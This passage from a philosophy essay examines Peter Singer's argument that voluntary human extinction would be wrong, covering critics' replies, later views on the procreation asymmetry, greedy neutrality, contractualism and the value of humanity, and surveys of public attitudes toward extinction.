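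Singer is also less optimistic in the book than in the essay. He grants that there may be more misery than happiness in the actual universe, and claims only that a universe in which life was really good for everyone, without terrible suffering, would be better than an empty one. This doesn't contradict his 2010 verdict, since most human lives could be good even if the agony of the worst-off people and animals outweighs all the happiness. But the comparison of universes therefore doesn't show that Party & Go would be wrong for us. To show that, Singer must still either judge actual lives favorably or rely on his hope that our descendants will live more like the people in the Peopled Universe.

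### Replies to the new argument

Kazez (2011), in *The Empty Universe*, thinks Singer is complicating his theory to avoid the gloomy result that the most barren world is the best. She seems to be right, because Singer could already condemn Business as Usual and the woman who did not wait with the debit view, and he needed a new kind of value only for Party & Go. That doesn't make the new value a mistake, since most people would count it against a theory if it implied that bare rock is better than a world of happy families.

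But Singer could have dropped the debit view instead. If every satisfied preference is a positive good, each person in the invented example is worth 990 − 10 = +980, and the Peopled Universe ranks first without appeal to any other values. Kazez objects that we would then have a reason to give people a burning desire for marshmallows and feed them marshmallows. She is also dissatisfied with the debit view, because she thinks it is good for people to have preferences about music or who is president, even if they don't get what they want.

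Several philosophers commented on the extract online, and Singer replied to them. Jan Narveson denied that any value is independent of preferences. He wrote that people who prefer an empty universe have weird preferences but are entitled to them. He also thought that we have no duties to future people, because they can't make agreements with us or do anything for us in return. Singer replied that on this view we would also owe nothing to people with profound intellectual disabilities, unless they had relatives who cared about them. He accused Narveson of confusing a legal right to hold an opinion with whether the opinion is justified. But he left Narveson's main objection, which was about whether there are moral facts that an opinion could get wrong, largely unanswered, and only recommended Parfit's forthcoming *On What Matters*.

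Leslie Francis argued that a utilitarian must allow larger credits to outweigh a debit, so the debit view can't prove that people are irreplaceable. Singer agreed, saying he meant only that creating a being with an equally good life doesn't make up for killing one who wants to live. He accepted that creating one with a much better life might. Francis also worried that if creating people has intrinsic value, we will have to create more and more of them. Singer answered that this depends on what we think is valuable. Someone who most values solitude in a vast wilderness will want a small population. Even that person has reason to reject Party & Go, because it leaves nobody to enjoy the wilderness.

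Mark Bernstein asked why a preference utilitarian should object to killing him if a near copy, who could exist only after his death, would satisfy more preferences. Singer repeated that satisfying the copy's preferences would only cancel the copy's own debits and could not make up for thwarting Bernstein's desire to live. But he conceded that the debit view has problems, and said he was now more open to the idea that some things are good regardless of what anyone currently prefers.

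### Singer's later views

In "Preventing Human Extinction" (2013), a short essay, Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matt Wage argue for doing more to protect humanity from catastrophes such as asteroid impacts. They hold that the worst thing about extinction would be the loss of all future generations, rather than the billions of deaths. If the eruption of the Toba supervolcano some 70,000 years ago had wiped out our ancestors, they suggest, the suffering it caused would have been trivial compared with the loss of everyone who has lived since. This argument considerably strengthens the 2010 verdict, because the loss of future generations is just as great when everyone consents to extinction as when an asteroid kills people without their consent.

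Singer has been more cautious about campaigning on extinction risk. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed*, he supports work on the long-term future but is uneasy about extinction risk becoming the public face of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited time and money. He suspects that poverty and animal suffering appeal to more people. This concern is about persuasion and doesn't change his verdict on extinction.

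In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defended hedonism and the objectivity of ethics, which gave him the answer to Narveson that he had lacked in 2011. His move to hedonistic utilitarianism also simplified his case against extinction, because he no longer had to overcome the debit view or weigh a second kind of value. If future lives would contain more pleasure than pain, that is a reason to let them happen. But the case now depends entirely on that balance, and if sheep would have a better balance than people, Singer has to prefer sheep. Hedonism also doesn't settle whose pleasure counts. As McMahan notes, a hedonist could accept the prior existence view and see no reason to create anyone.

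On that question Singer has sounded less certain than his 2013 essay suggests. In *Animal Liberation Now* (2023), when discussing people who eat meat only from animals that have lived well, he remains in doubt about whether it is good to create beings who will probably have happy lives, and whether this could justify killing them. He still sees the force of the argument that if we can harm a child by conceiving it with a painful, fatal condition, we should also be able to benefit a child by conceiving it with good prospects, but he says only that he is less sure than he used to be that this idea is nonsense. If creating happy beings is not good, his 2010 verdict loses its main support.

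Singer's most recent comments are in his 2025 *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, which introduces an issue about his work. He calls his 2011 combination of values awkward and explains that he began to doubt preference utilitarianism around the time his publisher's deadline arrived. He grants that McMahan's essay in the same issue "ably indicates" the difficulties the combination caused.

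McMahan objects that Singer cannot both reject anti-natalism and hold that persons are irreplaceable. If love and pleasure can outweigh the unsatisfied preferences in a new life, then enough love and pleasure in enough new lives can outweigh one person's desire to go on living, and we could kill that person to make room for them. If love and pleasure can never outweigh an unsatisfied preference, then nobody should have children, since every child will have some unsatisfied preferences. Singer might limit this second rule to the desire to stay alive, but most people die with that desire unsatisfied, so creating them would still be wrong.

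To reject Party & Go, Singer has to accept that the good in new lives can outweigh their unsatisfied preferences, and that people are replaceable in principle. A hedonist who holds the total view already accepts this. Singer declined to reply to his critics in detail and invited younger philosophers sympathetic to his work to do so.

### Are most lives worth living?

As a hedonist, Singer depends even more on his premise that most lives are worth living. The *World Happiness Report 2025* uses polls in which Gallup asks people in more than 140 countries to imagine a ladder, where 10 is the best possible life for them and 0 is the worst, and to say where they stand. The average answer for 2022 to 2024 was 7.7 in Finland, 6.7 in the United States, 4.4 in India and 1.4 in Afghanistan.

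To use these figures, Singer would need to know the point on the ladder below which a life is not worth living, and Gallup doesn't ask people where that is. If it is 5, the average for India, the world's most populous country, is below it. If it is 3, almost every national average is above it, although many individuals still rate their lives lower.

Benatar would not accept the figures wherever we put that point, because he thinks people overrate their lives. He blames this partly on their habit of comparing their lives with other human lives. The ladder encourages that habit, because people naturally picture the best possible life for them as a very good human life. Gallup can also interview only people who already exist. Benatar would deny that the life of someone who answers 7 was worth starting, even though it may well be worth continuing.

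## What philosophers have said about extinction by consent

Most of the philosophers who have since written about painless, voluntary extinction were not answering Singer. McMahan did reply to him in 2025, but to *Practical Ethics* rather than the essay. Johann Frick and Melinda Roberts start from Glover's drug, and Andreas Mogensen starts from Benatar and Nils Holtug, who wrote six years before Singer's essay. But all of them deal with questions that Singer left open. One is whether the procreation asymmetry favors extinction. The other is whether extinction can be wrong if everyone agrees to it and it wrongs nobody.

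### Holtug's argument and greedy neutrality

Holtug imagines that the last few people on earth can either have children and continue the human race or have none and let it end, and that they would be equally happy either way. A few of their billions of possible descendants would surely be miserable. Holtug argues that, under the procreation asymmetry, this misery counts against creating the descendants, while "the happiness of the rest would count for nothing", so extinction would be better. The same reasoning gave a result of −50 in the earlier example of 100 future people.

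In *Do not go gentle*, Mogensen (2021) replies that Holtug needs another premise. Mogensen states the asymmetry as the claim that adding a bad life makes an outcome worse, while adding a good life makes it neither better nor worse. Holtug's conclusion follows only if a bad thing plus a neutral thing is always bad. The philosopher John Broome had shown that a neutral life can't simply count as zero, so this premise can't be defended by pointing out that −50 plus 0 is −50.

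Suppose that one person exists, with a life worth 5. We could add a second person with a life worth 5, or the same second person with a life worth 6. If adding a good life had exactly zero value, both larger populations would be exactly as good as the original, and therefore as good as each other. But the one with the life worth 6 is better, because the second person is better off and nobody is worse off. So "neutral" has to mean something looser, namely that the larger population is neither better than the smaller one, nor worse, nor exactly as good.

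This kind of neutrality has the surprising consequence that adding a neutral life can offset a loss to someone else. If one person has a welfare of 5, adding a second person at 1 doesn't make things worse. Having both at 4 is surely better than having one at 5 and the other at 1, since the total rises from 6 to 8 and they are equal. So two people at 4 can't be worse than one person at 5, even though the first person has lost a unit of welfare and the only other change is the addition of a supposedly neutral life. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy" because the neutral life absorbs the loss, and he takes this as a reason to reject neutrality. Mogensen thinks that anyone who accepts the asymmetry should also accept the greed.

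Good lives can absorb bad lives in the same way. Applied to the 100 people, the argument needs an imaginary middle case:

| Outcome | Who lives | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | None of the 100 | |
| Modest future | 100 people at +1 | Not worse than extinction, because adding good lives is neutral |
| Mixed future | 95 people at +10, five at −10 | Better than the modest future, if gains of 855 outweigh losses of 55 |

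If the mixed future is better than the modest one, and the modest one is no worse than extinction, then the mixed future is no worse than extinction.

The weak point is the last row, where five people drop from a tolerable life to a miserable one so that 95 others can gain. Someone who won't accept an innocent child's severe suffering for the sake of other people's happiness can reject that trade, and the asymmetry doesn't require them to accept it. Mogensen claims only that such trades are plausible and consistent with the asymmetry. He has therefore shown that people who believe in the asymmetry need not favor extinction, though some still could. Greedy neutrality also doesn't help if most lives are bad. With 40 people at +10 and 60 at −10, moving from the modest future to the mixed one would mean that the 40 gain a total of 360 and the 60 lose a total of 660.

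Mogensen uses a similar argument against Benatar, this time about the good and bad parts of a single life. Benatar accepts that a life without any pain is no worse than never existing. But ninety delightful years with one pricked finger seem better than ninety mildly pleasant years without any pain. If they are, and the mildly pleasant life is no worse than never existing, the delightful life can't be worse than never existing. Benatar could answer that pleasure counts when we compare two lives but not when we compare a life with never existing, so we can't chain the comparisons together. That would save his conclusion, but he would have to give up the ordinary assumption that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

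Mogensen admits in his later survey that, under greedy neutrality, good lives can absorb good things too. Suppose again that there is one person at 5, and that adding a second person at 1 raises the first to 6. Two people at 5 would be better than 6 and 1, but by neutrality they are not better than one person at 5. So 6 and 1 can't be better than one person at 5 either, despite the first person's gain. In the same way, billions of good future lives could absorb whatever else might make human survival valuable. Greedy neutrality lets a believer in the asymmetry deny that extinction would be better, but it doesn't support Singer's view that extinction would be worse.

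Frick once accepted greedy neutrality but has since tried to avoid it by arguing that the value of an outcome can depend on what else we could have chosen. Leaving the second person at 1 is unjust if we could have given both people 4, but not if we couldn't. He can then say that one person at 5 is better than two at 4. Mogensen objects that these outcomes could also come about without anyone choosing them, and it is hard to see why their ranking should then change.

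### McMahan and Roberts on the people who never exist

In "Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation" (2024), McMahan calls extinction "the worst of all practically possible events". He asks why this would be so in the case of Glover's drug, which benefits everyone alive. He concludes that the explanation has to involve the people who would otherwise have had good lives. In his view, these people matter for their own sakes, even if they never exist, and a good life benefits the person who has it.

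Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, agrees with all of this but thinks McMahan's conclusion doesn't follow, because a person can matter without all of that person's losses mattering. She proposes that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists at some time in that outcome. On this view, a miserable child's suffering counts against the world in which the child lives, but the loss of a good life doesn't count against a world in which the child who would have had it never exists.

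To make this plausible, she imagines holding a bobcat kitten that she could rescue or leave to a terrible fate. Breeding twenty happy kittens wouldn't make up for abandoning this one, and she doubts that thirty or forty would. She directs this at people who give some weight to the happiness of new beings but less than to the suffering of existing ones. That position would be enough to support Singer's verdict. She wants them to say how many happy new lives would make up for abandoning an existing creature. But her example may only show that we owe more to a creature in our care, which wouldn't mean that a happy new kitten is worth nothing.

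McMahan also considers populating a distant planet, where most of the settlers' lives would be good but a smaller number would certainly be bad. If the good lives count for nothing, he says, we must leave the planet empty, which he finds hard to believe. Roberts agrees that we may populate it, but she bases this on each possible person's chances. In the example of the 100 people, if nobody can tell in advance who will be unlucky, each has a 95% chance of a life worth +10 and a 5% chance of one worth −10, an average of +9. She compares this to a parent who takes a small risk of ruining a child's life for a large chance of greatly improving it.

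However, Roberts still thinks, like Holtug, that the populated planet is a worse outcome than the empty one. She denies only that we must therefore choose the empty one. Her comparison with the parent is also doubtful. The parent's child exists whatever happens and would otherwise have a life worth nothing, so the parent has a loss to prevent. By Roberts's own rule, people suffer no loss that counts if they are never created, so it is unclear what justifies exposing them to a 5% risk of misery by creating them.

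McMahan ends his paper with a dilemma. If we have only a weak reason to create a happy person, then our reasons to prevent extinction and to create a better-off child instead of a worse-off one are both weaker than many people believe. If the reason is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept. The first option seems less damaging in the case of extinction, because extinction would prevent billions of lives, and many weak reasons could add up to a strong one. But that answer doesn't help with Parfit's woman who refuses to wait three months to have a better-off child, because her choice concerns only one child.

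### If everyone agrees, who could complain?

In 2017 Elizabeth Finneron-Burns approached extinction as a contractualist. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject, so an objection has to come from someone with a stake in the matter. She considered four objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, it would end rational life and civilization, it would bring suffering or death to people alive now, and it would traumatize them. She accepted only the last two, because people who never exist can't reject anything and no particular person can complain about the loss of civilization.

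On the contractualist view, if the last generation is happy and everyone in it has agreed, nobody has a complaint and the choice is not wrong, which contradicts Singer's verdict. Consent is therefore essential, but it would be harder to get than Singer's scenario suggests. A two-year-old can't agree to sterilization, but would be among the last people alive, growing old with nobody younger to provide food or medical care. A contractualist can therefore condemn any realistic version of the plan for the sake of today's children. This objection doesn't apply to Singer's imaginary version, in which everyone agrees and nobody minds.

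Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge the assumption that people who never exist have no claims. They say that Finneron-Burns and Frick both assume this, though neither theory requires it. If they are right, a contractualist could object to the last-generation scenario on behalf of the people who would never be born. But when a couple stops at two children, the third child they could have had would seem to have the same claim. Beard and Kaczmarek then need to explain why the couple may ignore it, perhaps because raising an unwanted child is a heavy burden. Nobody in Singer's scenario wants children either, so that explanation might excuse the last generation too.

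In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard also argue that a unanimous decision to die out would wrong people who have already lived. Our ancestors "sacrificed life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, and dying out would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. This argument avoids the puzzles about possible people, because our ancestors actually existed. It also seems that we can wrong the dead, for example by breaking a promise to them.

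But many of those sacrifices have already succeeded. A soldier who died in 1944 so that his children could live in freedom achieved his aim if they did, whether or not humanity continues for another thousand years. The argument works better for someone who hoped to benefit people in the distant future. Even then, it is hard to see how a gift that nobody asked for could oblige later generations to have children. If it could, every generation that made sacrifices would add to the next one's obligations.

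### The value of humanity itself

Frick thinks that extinction could be bad without being bad for anyone. He believes that humanity is valuable for its own sake, like a great work of art, a culture or a natural wonder, and that people who appreciate such things will want them to last. He adds that humanity should survive in a flourishing state, and that the reason to preserve it could be outweighed if future lives were very bad. On this account, extinction by consent would be like everyone agreeing to burn every painting in the Louvre, which would leave nobody with a complaint but would still destroy something valuable.

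It is less clear what has this value. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns (2024) points out that philosophers use the word "humanity" in many ways without clear agreement. If Frick's value belongs to the species, a few thousand people on an island might preserve it as well as eight billion do. If it belongs to human achievements, a painting or a proof might keep some of its value after the last person dies. If Frick had kept greedy neutrality, the many good lives needed to continue the species could have neutralized the value of its survival.

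Samuel Scheffler also thinks humanity has value of its own, but he is best known for arguing that people alive today need posterity. Sinclair (2020) explains in *Why should we care if humans die out?* that medical researchers and political activists often work toward goals that will be reached only after their deaths. Teachers, artists and scholars take part in traditions they expect others to continue. If humanity were about to end, much of this work would lose its point.

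Scheffler's argument is a strong reply to the no-losers defense of sterilization. Singer can stipulate that people don't mind being the last generation, but they could still lose something. A woman who has spent thirty years working on a cure that needs another sixty loses the purpose of her work, even if she doesn't mind. The argument applies less well to friendship, good food or a game of cards, so a generation devoted to partying might lose little. Scheffler could answer that such people have already given up much of what makes life worthwhile, but he would then be criticizing their way of life more than their decision to die out.

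In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues that anyone who adds a special value of humanity to the value of people's lives will be unable to say how large that special value is. He compares a future in which every life is barely worth living with one in which every life is barely not worth living. He expects defenders of the special value to prefer the first future to extinction, but to prefer extinction to the second. He then turns the first future into the second by changing one life at a time.

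If 100 people each have a life worth either +1 or −1, a future with 50 of each has a total of 0. Making one of the good lives bad leaves 49 good and 51 bad, for a total of −2. If the value of humanity can't outweigh −2, it is smaller than the difference between one slightly good life and one slightly bad one, which is much less than Frick or Scheffler had in mind. If it can, they have to say at what point it no longer outweighs the bad, whether at 40 good lives and 60 bad ones or at 30 and 70, and Fanciullo thinks any answer would be arbitrary. They could say that over some range neither survival nor extinction is better, much as neither Einstein nor Bach was clearly the greater genius, but they would still have to say where that range ends.

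Fanciullo asks for more precision than we usually expect. Nobody can say how many mild headaches are as bad as a broken leg, yet we still think both matter. His argument is better read as a complaint that Frick and Scheffler haven't said even roughly how much humanity is worth. Singer left the same question open in 2011 when he added values that don't depend on preferences. Fanciullo prefers to count only the welfare in future lives. That avoids the problem, but it brings back the total view's reason to create happy people, which many of these philosophers were trying to do without.

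Owen Clifton considers whether the value lies in rational activity, such as thinking, planning and acting for reasons. His abstract, posted by Queen's University, raises two objections to utilitarian accounts. One is Narveson's slogan about making people happy. The other is that a dystopia could contain more net happiness than a utopia by being larger. For example, a thousand people at +1 have more net happiness in total than fifty at +10. Clifton argues that similar objections apply even more strongly to rational activity. He says we have reason to make people rational, but not to make rational people. The dystopia objection also seems to carry over, since people can reason well under a tyranny.

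### What people say when researchers ask them

Many of these arguments appeal to intuitions, and psychologists have begun to test whether other people share them. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a question from Parfit. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. They classed those who chose the latter as finding extinction "uniquely bad", because that difference involves fewer deaths but also the loss of humanity's whole future.

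The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to this version or to one of four others, and repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. In the sterilization version, the catastrophe leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children but kills nobody.

| Version | Britain: found extinction uniquely bad | United States: found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23.5% (50 of 213) | 18.8% (27 of 144) |
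| People become sterile | 46.6% (97 of 208) | 28.8% (44 of 153) |
| Zebras die | 44.3% (98 of 221) | 34.6% (55 of 159) |
| People die, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50.3% (97 of 193) | 39.5% (58 of 147) |
| People die, but survivors' descendants would have a very long and happy future | 76.7% (165 of 215) | 66.9% (105 of 157) |

In Britain, the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad roughly doubled when the scenario involved sterility instead of death. The American difference was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The researchers think that when a catastrophe kills people, participants focus on the victims and neglect the future. The British result fits this explanation well, but the American result supports it only weakly.

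But unlike in Singer's scenario, people in the sterilization version become sterile in a catastrophe, without agreeing to it. Participants may also have thought about the people left alive. If 20% of people can still have children, there will be young people to grow food and run hospitals, but if nobody can, the last generation will grow old without that support. Someone could therefore find total sterility uniquely bad without caring whether future people exist.

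Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked whether extinction within the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither, but did not repeat the sterilization comparison. In two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, 69% and 66% said it would be bad, and about 7% said it would be good. In a Chinese sample of 143, 70% said bad and 9% said good. The earlier team had found that 78% of 183 Americans called extinction bad when given only the choices "bad" and "not bad". These small online samples don't represent whole countries, but they suggest that the commenters on Singer's essay, about half of whom favored a world without people by Cheaney's count, were far from typical.

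Coleman and colleagues found that people considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average still thought a painless one bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. Schubert and colleagues had also asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was 4.45 out of 7, close to the middle of the scale. So people may dislike the idea of extinction for reasons closer to Frick's and Scheffler's than to the total view.

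These surveys can't show that extinction by consent would be wrong, because neither team asked about it and a majority can be mistaken or, as Benatar would say, biased. They are more useful for checking philosophers' claims that common sense supports them. Most people seem to think extinction would be bad, as McMahan says, but few who answered the plain version of Parfit's question thought losing the future was worse than the first several billion deaths.
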